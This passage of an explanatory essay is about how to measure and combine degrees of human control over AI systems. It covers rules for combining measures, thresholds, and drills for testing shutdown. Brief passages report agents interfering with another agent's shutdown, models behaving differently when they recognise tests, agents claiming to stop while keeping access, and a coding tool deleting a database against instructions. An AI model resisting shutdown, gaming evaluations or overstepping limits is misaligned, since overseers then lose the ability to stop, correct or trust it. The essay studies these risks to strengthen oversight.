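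Nobody can yet compute either measure for a whole society. The exact method in the 2025 paper works only for small models that never return to an earlier state. A model with 100 yes-or-no facts about a country has about 10³⁰ possible states, and the method also needs a prediction of how each person would pursue every goal. For larger models, Heitzig and Potham propose approximating the measure with machine learning, but they tried this only in the gridworld and warn that in general the learning process might not settle on a stable answer. In 2026 they were still planning to develop methods that work at large scale.

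Large studies of AI use measure something narrower than the futures people can still reach. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) covers 250,000 conversations and rates how much control the human kept over the task, from none to continuous involvement. This rating doesn't show which outcomes were open to the person, because someone who delegates a whole task may still get exactly what they want, and someone involved throughout may have had no other choice.

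Ruiz-Serra and colleagues measure control over a single system more directly, by how much an observer could learn about what a person was trying to do from what happened. The observer can infer people's aims if they always get what they aim for, but learns nothing if the outcome is always the same. Calculating a minimum for this quantity takes only two figures: how often people attain the goal they pursue, and how many of the listed goals an average interaction satisfies, intended or not. With eight goals and one satisfied each time, the minimum is 2.25 bits out of a possible 3 at a 90% success rate, about 0.6 bits at 50%, and zero at one in eight, which is no better than chance.

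The organisation would have to record what each person wanted, and its logs would miss anyone who had given up using the system. It would also have to publish the success rate itself, because if a faulty system always gave people the wrong one of two outcomes, the outcomes would show exactly what each person wanted even though nobody got it.

A benefits office could also test a short list of goals directly. Suppose testers posing as claimants pursue eight goals, such as correcting an underpayment or reaching an official, and achieve each 90% of the time. With ζ = 2, they have about 2.7 bits. A year after the office adopts an AI system, they still achieve four of the goals 90% of the time but the other four only 30%, which leaves about 1.8 bits. The eight success rates would be more useful to the office than the number of bits, because they would show which goals had become harder to achieve.

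## Combining the measures into one assessment

A minister choosing between two AI systems for a benefits office may have figures for latency, reversal cost, intervention cost, breadth and contestable share, and still not know which system would leave the public with more control. But if one system is at least as good as the other on every measure and better on at least one, it leaves the public with more control. Economists call this dominance.

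Dominance doesn't require anyone to decide how much each measure matters. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012), in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, prove that one option has at least as high a weighted average as another under every possible set of weights if and only if it is at least as good on every measure. If it is worse on one measure, a person who cares only about that measure will rank it lower. The units don't matter either, because the system that people can stop sooner is ahead on latency whether an auditor records hours or marks out of ten.

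However, dominance often cannot rank a pair. Foster and colleagues tried it on the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines measures of countries' health, education and living standards. In the 2004 data, Australia scored 0.006 more than Sweden and was ahead in all three areas, so its lead holds under any weights. Ireland led Canada by the same 0.006, but Canada was ahead on health, so their order depends on the weights. Dominance ranked only 4 of the 45 pairs among the top ten countries. Across all 177 countries it ranked about 70% of pairs, because rich countries also tend to be healthy and well educated.

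Dominance ranked far fewer pairs in indices with more components. In an earlier working paper, Foster, McGillivray and Seth found that it ranked 6.5% of pairs in an index of economic freedom with ten components and 1.5% in an environmental index with ten. The share depends on how often components rank a pair in opposite orders, not on the number of components alone, since adding a copy of an existing one changes nothing. If four measures of control were unrelated to one another, dominance would rank one pair in eight, and with five it would rank one in 16. If the system that is faster to stop also costs more to stop in 80% of pairs, dominance can rank at most the other 20%, regardless of the remaining measures.

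### Three systems, three rules

To rank the other pairs, people need a rule for combining several measures into a single composite score. Suppose auditors score three AI systems on four measures from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. A high latency score therefore means a quick response.

| System | Latency | Reversibility | Breadth | Contestability | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
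| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.5 |

Each system beats each of the others on at least one measure, so dominance cannot rank them. The arithmetic mean, which adds the four scores and divides by four, puts A first and B last. The geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the fourth root, reverses the order. The minimum, which is a system's worst score, also puts B first.

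With an arithmetic mean, a gain of 0.1 on one measure always makes up for a loss of 0.1 on another. If System A's contestability fell from 0.1 to 0, nobody could challenge any of its decisions, but a rise in breadth from 0.9 to 1 would keep its overall score the same.

With the geometric mean, doubling one score makes up for halving another. A gain of a given size therefore raises the mean most when it is in the system's lowest score, but high scores can still offset a low one. If A's contestability rose from 0.1 to 0.18, its geometric mean would be slightly higher than B's. But if that score is simply the share of decisions people can contest, they would still be unable to contest 82% of decisions.

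With the minimum, a high score on one measure can't offset a low score on another, but only the weakest measure affects the result. If A's other three scores fell from 0.9 to 0.2, its minimum would still be 0.1.

In 2010, UNDP replaced the arithmetic mean with the geometric mean in the Human Development Index (HDI). Its *Report of the United Nations Development Programme on statistics of human development* (2010) says the purpose was to make it harder for a high achievement in one area to substitute for a low one in another. Zambrano (2011), in *An Axiomatization of the Human Development Index*, found that the new formula penalises both low and uneven achievements, while the old one was not sensitive to unevenness. For example, a country with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 would have tied under the old formula with one that scored 0.7 in every area, but under the new formula it gets 0.62 and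 the other country still gets 0.7.

The geometric mean also has odd trade-offs. VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* examines them in the new HDI, and a measure of control would have them too. For system A, a rise in the contestability score from 0.1 to 0.1125 would offset a fall in the latency score from 0.9 to 0.8. If contestability were only 0.01, a rise to 0.01125 would be enough, even though hardly any claimant would notice it and everyone might notice the slower response in an emergency.

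Equal weights are also a choice. Foster and colleagues measure how safe a ranking is from changes in the weights:

robustness = lead / (lead + the other option's largest advantage on any one measure)

On the arithmetic mean, A leads B by 0.1. B's largest advantage over A is 0.5, on contestability, so the robustness of A's lead is 0.1 / 0.6, or about 17%. A stays ahead only while contestability has less than 37.5% of the weight, if the other three measures share the rest equally. C's lead over B has a robustness of 11%. Australia's lead over Sweden had a robustness of 100%, and Ireland's lead over Canada about 14%.

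Rankings can also depend on how auditors turn measurements into scores. Suppose people can halt system A in 10 hours and contest 40% of its decisions, while they need 60 hours to halt system B but can contest 60% of its decisions. If the latency score falls linearly to zero at 100 hours, A scores 0.9 on latency and B scores 0.4, so A has the higher arithmetic mean, 0.65 to 0.50. If the score reaches zero at 1,000 hours instead, the latency scores are 0.99 and 0.94, and B has the higher mean, 0.77 to 0.70. The ranking by geometric mean reverses in the same way.

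UNDP reduced this arbitrariness by setting the zero of each scale at roughly the minimum a society needs to survive. Latency can be measured as the share of problems that people stop within the window for action. That share has a natural zero, so nobody has to decide how many hours of delay should score zero.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, sorts loss-of-control incidents into five severity levels instead of averaging scores. In IST's *Q&A* (2026), one of the framework's creators explains that the step from level 3 to level 4 depends on whether people can still, at least in theory, reverse the situation. Levels are cruder than scores, but they make it easy to see which consideration decided the result.

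### Cost against time

All three rules treat latency and cost as separate facts about a system, but both depend on which intervention people choose, and a faster one usually costs more. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) warns that an emergency shutdown could disrupt daily operations around the world, and advises organisations to plan for one. A slower withdrawal would give them time to move their work elsewhere.

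It is better to show latency and cost as a curve that gives the lowest cost of an intervention taking effect within a given time. Suppose one ministry keeps clerks on standby to run its benefits system by hand. Another has no spare clerks, but its supplier can correct the AI model cheaply if given at least a week.

| Time allowed | Least cost with standby clerks | Least cost with a model that is cheap to correct |
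|---|---|---|
| One hour | $40 million | $200 million |
| One day | $15 million | $90 million |
| One week | $12 million | $8 million |
| 30 days | $10 million | $1 million |

The curves cross, so the ministry with clerks has more control over a fault that would do lasting harm within a day, and the other ministry has more control over a slow one. If a fault does $2 million of damage a day, the ministry with clerks does best to intervene within a day, at a total cost of $17 million including the damage. The other ministry does best to take a week, at a total cost of $22 million. If the fault does only $0.2 million of damage a day, the lowest totals are about $13 million for the ministry with clerks, which takes a week, and $7 million for the other, which takes 30 days.

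Separate figures for speed and cost would hide this and could seriously mislead readers. The ministry without clerks could truthfully report that it can stop its system within an hour and that it can intervene for $1 million, although no single intervention meets both figures.

Repeating the exercise each year would show whether control was growing or shrinking, for example after the first ministry dismissed its clerks.

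*From Emergence to Reversibility* (Han and Boyle, 2026) proposes a similar curve for groups of AI agents that work together. This "revocability frontier" shows the lowest risk of a forbidden outcome that a supervisor can achieve at each level of useful service. At one end of the curve, the supervisor shuts everything down, which leaves no risk and no service.

In their example, agents plan, check and dispatch deliveries. At first, the supervisor can close a region by withholding routes into it, without stopping deliveries elsewhere. The agents then learn to keep old routes and to repair broken communication links. Deliveries get faster and nobody breaks a rule. The supervisor can still withhold routes into a region, but this no longer keeps vehicles out. A gate that blocks any dispatch without current permission would restore the supervisor's control, as long as every dispatch has to pass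 through it.

Han and Boyle present this as a research agenda and haven't yet tested it on real systems. Still, the example shows why one measurement at deployment isn't enough. The supervisor's curve got worse while throughput and compliance, the figures most managers watch, looked fine.

### Causes that worsen several measures at once

A single cause can also worsen several measures at once. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay by Sourbut, a writer on AI risk, lists six properties that make an AI system hard to stop. The last column of the table applies his list to the measures of control.

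| Property | Why the system is hard to stop | What it is likely to worsen |
|---|---|---|
| Rapidity | It becomes powerful before people can react | Window for action |
| Imperceptibility | People don't notice its growing power or the harm it does | Latency, contestable share |
| Robustness | It has no single point of failure, so people have to find and stop many parts | Latency, intervention cost |
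| Dependence | People rely on it and would lose something if it stopped | Latency, intervention cost, reversal cost |
| Defence | The system, or an organisation that benefits from it, resists | Latency, intervention cost, breadth |
| Expansionism | It copies itself, spreads or grows | Latency, reversal cost, breadth |

Dependence slows a response because officials hesitate to order a stop that would hurt people. It also makes the stop more expensive and reversal slower. Sourbut expects dependence to be the most immediate obstacle, and thinks emotional attachment to AI systems may matter as much as economic reliance. He singles out expansionism because it often produces the other properties. A system that runs in a thousand places is harder to detect fully, harder to stop and probably useful to more people.

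Some of these properties are also good engineering. Software companies design services to survive power cuts and server failures, and customers want them to. The same design makes the services harder to stop deliberately.

Sourbut points out that enough of any one property can make a system very hard to unplug, which is a strong argument against averaging them. A system might have harmless levels of five properties and still be unstoppable because copies of it have spread to computers that nobody can find.

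Shared causes also create a risk of double counting. If a ministry's dependence on AI raises the cost of a halt and slows recovery, people suffer two losses, and an auditor can fairly count both. But if the auditor counts the same unpaid claimants in both the intervention cost and the reversal cost, the combined assessment will overstate the damage.

When the measures share causes, dominance can rank more pairs. A ministry that depends much less on AI than another may well do better on every measure, and the two can then be ranked without weights.

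### An expression for the capacity to intervene

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a preprint, list six factors that determine how well people can intervene in an AI-driven process. They write the relationship as:

C_int = f(L, O, A, I, D, B)

- L is the ability to locate the process.
- O is how well people can observe its important behaviour.
- A is whether someone has effective authority to intervene.
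- I is the ability to isolate or interrupt the relevant parts.
- D is how much important services depend on the system.
- B is the availability of independent backups.

The letter f stands for some way of combining the factors, which Sienicki and Sienicki deliberately leave unspecified. They call the expression "neither a calibrated index nor a specified functional relationship", and warn that there is no agreed way to measure society's broader capacity to control AI as a single number. They describe the control problem as a gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control, but note that nobody can subtract one from the other without first defining both in the same units.

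The same factor can even make intervention easier in one case and harder in another. Redundancy helps people intervene when it gives a hospital another way to run, but hinders them when it consists of spare copies of the dangerous process.

For one specified problem, though, people can partly fill in the formula by multiplying the chances that each step of an intervention succeeds. In the earlier example of faulty payments, chances of 90%, 50% and 95% gave a product of about 43%. Averaging them would give about 78%, which is misleadingly high for an arrangement that fails more than half the time. Dependence and backups affect the cost of the intervention, and therefore the chance that someone orders it, so they shouldn't be multiplied in as separate steps.

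Multiplying matches how interventions work, so nobody has to decide how much each weakness should count. But the result applies only to that problem. The same ministry might have a 95% chance of stopping a system that pays nobody, but only a 5% chance of stopping one that slightly underpays a minority.

*AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) proposes a single number, the "control mass" of each person, institution or AI system. Control mass is "decision-energy" multiplied by the fraction of decisions that can change things without substantive reversal by outsiders. By this measure, whoever has the largest control mass is in charge. An AI system with a decision-energy of 1,000 and a fraction of 10% would have a control mass of 100. A ministry with a decision-energy of 80 and a fraction of 90% would have 72, so the AI system would be in charge.

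This formula is useful because it accounts for where power lies as well as whether there is an off switch. But its result can depend entirely on how people measure decision-energy. If they measured the ministry's at 120 instead of 80, its control mass would be 108, and the ministry would again count as being in charge, even though nothing in the world had changed.

### How far to trust the inputs

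A good formula can't make up for poor measurements. With the arithmetic mean, lowering system C's latency score from 0.95 to 0.90 would erase its lead over B, and probably no one could measure latency that accurately.

Real incidents provide the best evidence about a whole response, including detection, but they are few and involve systems that may soon be obsolete. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly, which concluded that stopping OpenAI's agents in 2026 offers no assurance that people can keep control of more capable systems.

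Drills can fill some of the gaps, although each kind tests only part of a response. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which 15 to 20 senior officials at a time played Cabinet members facing a simulated AI emergency. Such an exercise can show how long ministers take to decide and whether they know who has the authority to act, but not whether their order would work, because there is no real system to stop.

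Cutting the electricity is a less reliable way to stop an AI system than it looks. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, found that neither federal nor state officials in the United States had a lawful way to quickly cut power to a system that had escaped its operator's control. Even if they had, data centres have their own backup power, which kept them running in two recent events when they lost grid power. An auditor who timed only how long it takes to disconnect a building would have recorded a successful stop even though the data centre was still running.

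Organisations can test the technical side with a stand-down drill, as described in Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*. Staff tell an agent to stop, then check that it has stopped all activity and can no longer reach any system. The agent's reply doesn't count as evidence, because an agent may agree to stop and still have access to files and accounts.

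Agents that work together need to be tested together. Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained* describes a study by Knecht, Schaller and colleagues, who tested whether AI agents from 17 models would interfere with another agent's shutdown. The agents interfered in 38.3% of runs with several agents, compared with 8.4% in control experiments. The settings were artificial, so the rates don't predict what would happen in an office, but an organisation that tested each agent alone could miss the problem.

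A few successful drills are only weak evidence that a stop is reliable. If a stop works in 10 drills out of 10, its true success rate could still be as low as about 74%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. Showing that it works at least 95% of the time takes 59 successes in a row. The drills also have to resemble a real emergency, because 59 successes during quiet periods are little evidence that the stop would work while the network is failing.

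Independent observers make this evidence more credible, because an organisation that runs its own drills can repeat a failed one and report only the success. On 18 September 2026, California's governor ordered officials to develop recommendations for emergency shutdown mechanisms, with ongoing independent checks of their effectiveness. Ongoing checks are important because a test can go out of date when the system changes. Han and Boyle suggest recording, for each way of stopping a system, the assumptions it relies on and the events that should trigger a new test. For the delivery gate, those events would include giving any agent new authority to send out vehicles.

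Some control works even though the records can't justify claiming it. For example, if nobody logged which agents have authority to send out vehicles, the gate may still stop every vehicle, but the supervisor has no grounds for saying that it does. A published score should include only control that someone can justify, even though it will sometimes underestimate what people could do.

Some inputs will have to come from expert estimates, because governments won't run certain tests, such as suspending a benefits system for a year to measure the cost. Assessors can check the experts by also asking them to predict results that will soon be known. If they expect the next drill to take two hours and it takes nine, their estimate of a two-year recovery deserves less trust.

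Publishing each input as a range would be more honest. One system would then clearly dominate another only if its worst plausible value were at least as good as the other's best on every measure, and better on at least one. Fewer pairs of systems would meet this test, but the resulting rankings would be much more likely to be correct.

### Gaming the score

Once a score affects a company's sales or a minister's reputation, people will look for the easiest way to raise it. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention the example of a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing to operate on very sick patients. A ministry could similarly improve its score by using AI only where mistakes are easy to undo on paper, and leaving the hard cases to a contractor whose systems nobody scores.

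The formula used to combine the measures affects which ones people improve. Suppose a company can raise its latency score by 0.1 for $1 million or its contestability score by 0.1 for $5 million. If the composite is an arithmetic mean, both improvements raise it equally, so the company will pay for the latency improvement, even if its decisions are almost impossible to challenge. If the composite is the minimum score, the company will work on its weakest measure but has no reason to maintain the others until one of them becomes the weakest. Publishing each measure separately makes gaming easier to see, but doesn't prevent it.

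Definitions can also be manipulated. A company could decide for itself what counts as a "serious" incident, then report that its agents never caused one. Han and Boyle would therefore define the forbidden outcome before testing begins, so that developers can't make a design look safe by narrowing the definition afterwards. The same should apply to the window for action, the system's boundary and the list of test problems.

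AI systems may also distort the results without anyone intending it. Somani and colleagues warn that models may behave differently in tests than in use, and that independent evaluators have done little to validate developers' methods for detecting a loss of control. Suppose an agent stops when told to in 99% of the tests it recognises as tests and in 80% of all other situations. If it recognises nine tests in ten, its measured rate is about 97%, and the public will believe that it fails to stop about once in 33 times, when in use it fails once in five.

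Testers can look for this by comparing obvious tests with well-disguised ones, or by stopping live systems without warning at times when little depends on them. A large difference between the results would be reason to distrust the higher figure. Similar results would be weaker evidence that the figure can be trusted, because the agent might have recognised the disguised tests too. It is safer to rely on stops that don't need the agent's cooperation, such as cutting off its access to accounts and tools, and to have outside observers check that the access is gone.

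## Whether degrees of control can replace a pass or fail test

Someone who can measure control in hours, dollars and percentages might want to stop asking whether humanity is "in control" of AI at all. The case for replacing that question has four steps:

1. Control varies by degree.
2. Any cut-off on a quantity that varies by degree is arbitrary.
3. An arbitrary cut-off should not decide whether a society's transition to advanced AI has succeeded.
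4. People should therefore drop the cut-off and report only the degrees.

The argument needs all of its first three steps, and each is only partly true. It is still appealing because, if a government set the pass mark for a composite score at 0.60, a country with 0.61 would pass and one with 0.59 would fail, although probably nobody could measure the difference.

The safest of these claims is that control varies by degree. Chin and colleagues agree that control "is not a binary state", and latency and cost clearly vary in amount. But a quantity can vary by degree and still have a zero. People who can contest 5% of an AI system's decisions have less control than people who can contest 50%, but people who can contest none have no control of this kind. Political scientists have argued for decades about whether such a zero matters for democracy.

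### The dispute over half-democracies

In 1989 Kenneth Bollen and Robert Jackman wrote that democracy is "always a matter of degree" and that sorting countries into democracies and non-democracies was a mistake. *Classifying Political Regimes* (Alvarez, Cheibub and colleagues, 1996) sorted 141 countries this way. It counted a country as a democracy only if contested elections filled both the legislature and the chief executive's office. An election is contested if the opposition has some chance of winning, would take office if it won, and could lose office in a later election.

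They describe a dictator in El Salvador who announced a free election in 1929, with a decree that put soldiers in the polling places "in case the Opposition wins". Calling that election slightly democratic would be odd. They think some democracies are more democratic than others, but that countries without contested elections are at "a natural zero point". Similarly, if no order can stop an AI system, a society has no ability to halt it, however many officials are entitled to give the order.

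Alvarez and colleagues' test for democracy had trouble with abilities that nobody had yet used. Botswana held multi-party elections with little repression, but the same party had won all of them since independence, so nobody knew whether it would give up power if it lost. In doubtful cases, the test counted a country as a democracy only if a ruling party had lost, which excluded Botswana. The party lost in 2024 and handed over power peacefully. Voters may have been able to remove the government for decades before anyone could observe it. A test of control over AI that counted only real shutdowns could likewise miss an ability to shut AI down that nobody had yet used.

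The choice of cut-off can also change what researchers find. Collier and Adcock (1999), in *Democracy and Dichotomies*, describe a study by Elkins in which a graded measure revealed effects of democracy on whether countries start wars that a two-way split would have missed. In another study, by Coppedge, the results changed with the cut-off. Lührmann, Lindberg and Tannenberg (2017), in *Regimes In the World (RIW)*, cite a count of at least 14 ways in which researchers have used Freedom House ratings to decide which countries are democracies, and at least 18 for another set of ratings, Polity.

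Collier and Adcock argued that the choice between a pass or fail test and degrees should depend partly on what researchers want to do. Someone who wants to date a country's transition to democracy needs a cutoff, while someone studying the effects of partial democracy needs degrees.

Whether to use two groups or a continuum can also depend on how many cases fall in between. When most countries clearly either had or lacked the main features of democracy, sorting them into two groups lost little information. But the share of countries in between doubled from 1990 to 1997, and Samuel Huntington, who had earlier used two groups, began to write about a continuum.

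Lührmann and colleagues combined the two approaches. In their classification, a democracy must hold free and fair multi-party elections and score above a cut-off on a continuous index. They publish the uncertainty in each classification, so readers can see which countries are too close to the cut-off to classify confidently. They accept that the cut-off is arbitrary, but their results differ from those of other datasets in only 7% to 12% of cases, so for most countries any sensible cut-off gives the same result.

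### Points that nobody chose

A cut-off can have no single correct place and still not be arbitrary. Many countries let people vote at 18, and 17 or 19 would be about as reasonable, but 5 or 40 would not. The argument for dropping cut-offs depends on treating any cut-off without a single correct place as arbitrary.

Some dividing points also exist whether or not anyone sets a pass mark. The control margin changes from positive to negative when people need more time to intervene than they have before the harm occurs. If hospitals will run out of an antibiotic in 72 hours, correcting the order after 71 hours prevents the shortage, but after 73 it does not. Nobody chose the 72-hour limit, although people did decide that a shortage was worth preventing.

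Reversal cost has a similar point, where it goes from large to infinite. In the earlier example of a benefits office that can increase its trained clerks fivefold each year, the office could eventually rebuild its staff from a single clerk, but not from none. Dismissing the last clerk therefore differs in kind from dismissing the second-to-last.

But some apparent thresholds come from how people define the requirement. Suppose the office's AI supplier will withdraw the system in two years. By then, a staff of 40 clerks could grow to 1,000, but a staff of 39 could grow only to 975. If the office must have 1,000 clerks by the deadline, its reversal cost becomes infinite when the staff falls from 40 to 39. In practice, the office would be 25 clerks short and would pay some people late. People should check that something important changes at a natural dividing point before relying on it.

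Even a real threshold can be hard to locate. Suppose the hospitals' window for action could be anything from 48 to 96 hours, with every value equally likely, and the health ministry takes 60 hours to respond. The chance that it responds in time is (96 − 60) / 48, or 75%. Because the window is uncertain, this chance falls gradually as the response time increases from 48 to 96 hours, and somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

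The ministry can decide how fast its response should be by comparing the value of each hour saved with its cost. Each hour saved, down to 48, raises the chance of success by about 2 percentage points. If the ministry expects one shortage that would do $100 million of harm, each hour saved is worth about $2.1 million. If saving an hour costs $1 million, the ministry should get its response down to 48 hours. If the shortage would do only $30 million of harm, each hour is worth about $0.6 million, and the ministry should stay at 60 hours. People can dispute each of these figures separately, which they can't do with a bare pass mark.

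The dividing point between pass and fail also differs from one harm to another. A society might have 72 hours to prevent a shortage of medicine, 90 days to stop underpaid claimants losing their homes and a few seconds to prevent a crash in share prices. It could have control over the first two and none over the third. Even a society that passed the test for nine harms out of ten might not survive the one it failed to prevent, so anyone judging whether a society is "in control of AI" would have to specify which harms they mean.

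The points also move as AI improves. If faster AI systems shortened the hospitals' window from 72 hours to 50, the ministry would still pass a legal test that required a response within 60 hours. A better law would require a response within half the window, as engineers often do for safety equipment. The ministry would fail that test even with the original 72-hour window, because it would have only 36 hours to respond, and the limit would shorten as the window shrank.

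Together these difficulties rule out a single permanent pass mark for AI. But a cut-off need not be arbitrary, because a society that doesn't know exactly where it would lose control has a reason to leave a wider safety margin.

### A one-year line for Iran

The next step in the argument is that an arbitrary cut-off should not decide whether a transition to advanced AI has succeeded. But somebody has to decide whether to deploy each system. A minister can start with a small trial, but must still decide whether to approve it. If the minister approves a system that scores 0.62 and refuses a similar one that scores 0.58, there is a cut-off between those scores, even if nobody has written it down. An unwritten cut-off is arguably worse than a written one, since it may change when a new minister arrives or a developer complains.

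Arms control shows how a partly arbitrary line can work. A country's breakout time is how long it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one nuclear bomb. Before the 2015 nuclear deal, American officials estimated Iran's breakout time at two to three months. They wanted the deal to raise it to at least a year and keep it there for at least ten years.

The negotiators wanted Iran's breakout time, which was the window for action in this case, to be longer than a response would take, with some margin. If Iran raced for a bomb, inspectors would have to notice, governments would have to agree on a response, and the response would have to take effect. Two weeks would have been too short for all this. Among the periods that were long enough, the negotiators chose a year because it was a round number, though 11 months would have been almost as good.

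Nobody can observe breakout time directly, so the deal limited things that inspectors could count. Iran could enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 centrifuges and keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. The stockpile limit bound Iran, and everyone could tell when it was broken, even though a bomb did not become possible at exactly 301 kilograms. Inspectors reported for more than three years that Iran was keeping to the main limits. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. In early 2023, a senior Pentagon official estimated the breakout time at about 12 days.

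A pass or fail report on the Iran nuclear deal would have recorded a breach in both 2019 and 2023, although the position was much worse in 2023. Governments could tell from the limits when Iran had broken the deal, and from the estimated breakout time how urgent the problem had become.

The one-year standard also had weaknesses that a standard for AI might share. It covered the time needed to produce the uranium but not the time needed to build a working bomb, and a secret enrichment site could have made the estimate wrong. Barack Obama acknowledged in 2015 that after about 13 years, better centrifuges could reduce the breakout time almost to zero. The estimate also depended on inspectors having access. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, inspectors could no longer verify the country's stockpile of enriched uranium, so any estimate of breakout time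 became much less reliable.

Judging whether a whole transition to advanced AI has succeeded is different from deciding whether to deploy a system. A historian could judge the transition by describing what people could still stop, undo and contest, without setting a pass mark. In that case, the objection to arbitrary cut-offs is reasonable. But if a government announced that the transition had succeeded, it might cut the budget for overseeing AI. The announcement would in effect be a decision, and people would be entitled to know what standard the government had used.

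### Counting the poor, then measuring how poor they are

Cut-offs and degrees can also work together in a single measure. Alkire and Foster (2009), in *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement*, proposed a method that uses two kinds of cut-off. One kind sets a minimum in each area of life, such as income or schooling, and people below it are deprived in that area. The other sets how many deprivations make a person poor. The method then produces a graded measure:

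M₀ = H × A

H is the share of people who are poor, and A is the average share of areas in which poor people are deprived.

Suppose auditors assess 100 AI systems on five measures of control, and count a system as poorly controlled if it falls short on at least two. If 20 systems are poorly controlled, the share of poorly controlled systems (H) is 0.2. If those 20 fall short on three of the five measures on average, the average share of measures they fall short on (A) is 0.6, and the two multiplied together (M₀) give 0.12. If one of the 20 then falls short on another measure, M₀ rises to 0.122, but H stays at 0.2, so a count of failed systems wouldn't show the change.

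Unlike an average, the method also prevents a shutdown that is faster than necessary from offsetting decisions that nobody can contest.

Alkire and Foster call any particular minimum "somewhat arbitrary" and recommend testing whether nearby values change the results. They also varied the number of deprivations needed to count as poor, using survey data on 45,884 American adults in four areas: income, health, health insurance and schooling. For Hispanic adults, the poverty measure M₀ was 0.30 when one deprivation was enough and 0.01 when all four were required. The ranking of the groups was the same at every cut-off, with Hispanic adults highest, followed by African-American adults and then white adults.

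In 2010 UNDP, the United Nations' development agency, adopted a version of the method for its global poverty index. The index counts people as poor if they are deprived in at least a third of the weighted indicators. That cutoff is arbitrary, but publishing it lets people compare countries and check how much the results depend on it.

Requiring at least two shortfalls would be a serious problem for AI, because a system that nobody could ever reverse would not count as poorly controlled if it did well on everything else. If one shortfall were enough, that system would count as poorly controlled, but most others probably would too, since few do well on every measure. Alkire and Foster describe a compromise in which one area gets half the total weight. If that area were reversibility, a system would count as poorly controlled if people couldn't reverse it, or if it fell short on all four of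 the other measures.

### Apollo's three grades of event

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has applied degrees and categories to loss of control itself. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Only 12 were specific enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They plotted these 12 by severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They then divided the graph into three categories.

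| Category | What it covers | Where it begins | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, fairly easy to contain | No minimum | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult but possible to contain | About $1.4 billion of damage | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | The most severe and permanent events, such as human extinction | Existential catastrophe | 4 |

Stix and colleagues reserve the term "loss of control" for the two categories above deviation. Under their scheme, an AI coding tool's deletion of a company's database, despite an instruction to change nothing, counts only as a deviation.

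The $1.4 billion threshold comes from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national event if it cost at least $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation. The same assessment used $100 million for floods and hurricanes, so they could have set the threshold much lower. This would not have reclassified any of the 12 scenarios, because even the least damaging caused about $30 billion of damage. Real incidents may cause less, though, and then the choice of threshold would matter more. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the work, describes the categories as "approximate rather than numerically sharp".

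The second axis adds less than it seems to. The scenarios included little information about persistence, so Stix and colleagues used the same estimate of economic damage for both axes. They considered the two axes nearly equivalent for these 12 cases. But the graph can't distinguish a costly event that people stopped quickly from an equally costly one that they struggled to stop.

The taxonomy also grades events rather than how much control people still have. Suppose faulty AI systems in two countries each do $1 billion of damage. In the first country, staff notice within minutes and shut the system down. In the second, nobody can shut it down, and the damage ends only because the system has emptied every bank account it can reach. Judged by economic damage, both events are deviations, even though the second country had no control. A country that had lost every means of stopping its AI systems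 would have no grade until something went wrong.

Apollo Research's concept of a "state of vulnerability" comes closer to measuring ability. A society is in this state when at least one AI system has, or could get, enough capability and access for a single malfunction to cause a bounded or strict loss of control. A society can be in this state before any harm occurs. But this is another yes-or-no condition, and Apollo Research doesn't specify how much capability or access is enough.

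### Same score, different prospects

People who accept that control comes in degrees can still use the measures in three ways: publish scores alone, use a pass or fail test alone, or publish scores and add floors. A floor is a minimum on a particular measure that high values on other measures can't make up for.

Suppose auditors score two societies from 0 to 1 on each of four measures and average the results. Both societies dismissed most of their benefits staff years ago. The first is now training new clerks and can be independent of its AI system in three years. The second has no trained staff, no old software and no other supplier, and its auditors can find no way for it to become independent.

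| Society | Latency | Reversibility | Breadth | Contestability | Average now | Average two years ago |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Unable to recover | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The two societies have the same average today, but the separate scores show that the second cannot reverse course, and the earlier averages show that the two are moving in opposite directions. Someone who favours scores alone could fairly reply that nobody should look only at today's average. For a researcher, the fuller set of scores is probably enough. But scores don't oblige a government to act, and a minister in the second society could truthfully announce that its control was equal to its neighbour's.

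A test with a pass mark of 0.5 would fail both societies. The first would get no credit for two years of progress and might stop paying for the training. A test based only on whether a society could still recover would pass the first and fail the second, which is the most important difference between them, but it would also give the first society the same result as one that scored 0.9 on everything. Using only pass or fail tests has advantages, because everyone understands the result and officials find it harder to explain away. Such tests may be the best choice when outsiders can verify only a few facts.

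With a floor of 0.1 on reversibility, the second society would fail regardless of its other scores, while the first would pass and could still see how much it had to improve. Societies below the floor should be graded too. Giovanni Sartori, a political scientist, wanted to first decide which countries were democracies and then grade only those. Robert Dahl objected that countries below any such line vary enormously, and that the direction and speed of their change matter morally. Dahl's view suits control over AI better, because a society that fails the test especially needs to know whether it is getting closer to passing.

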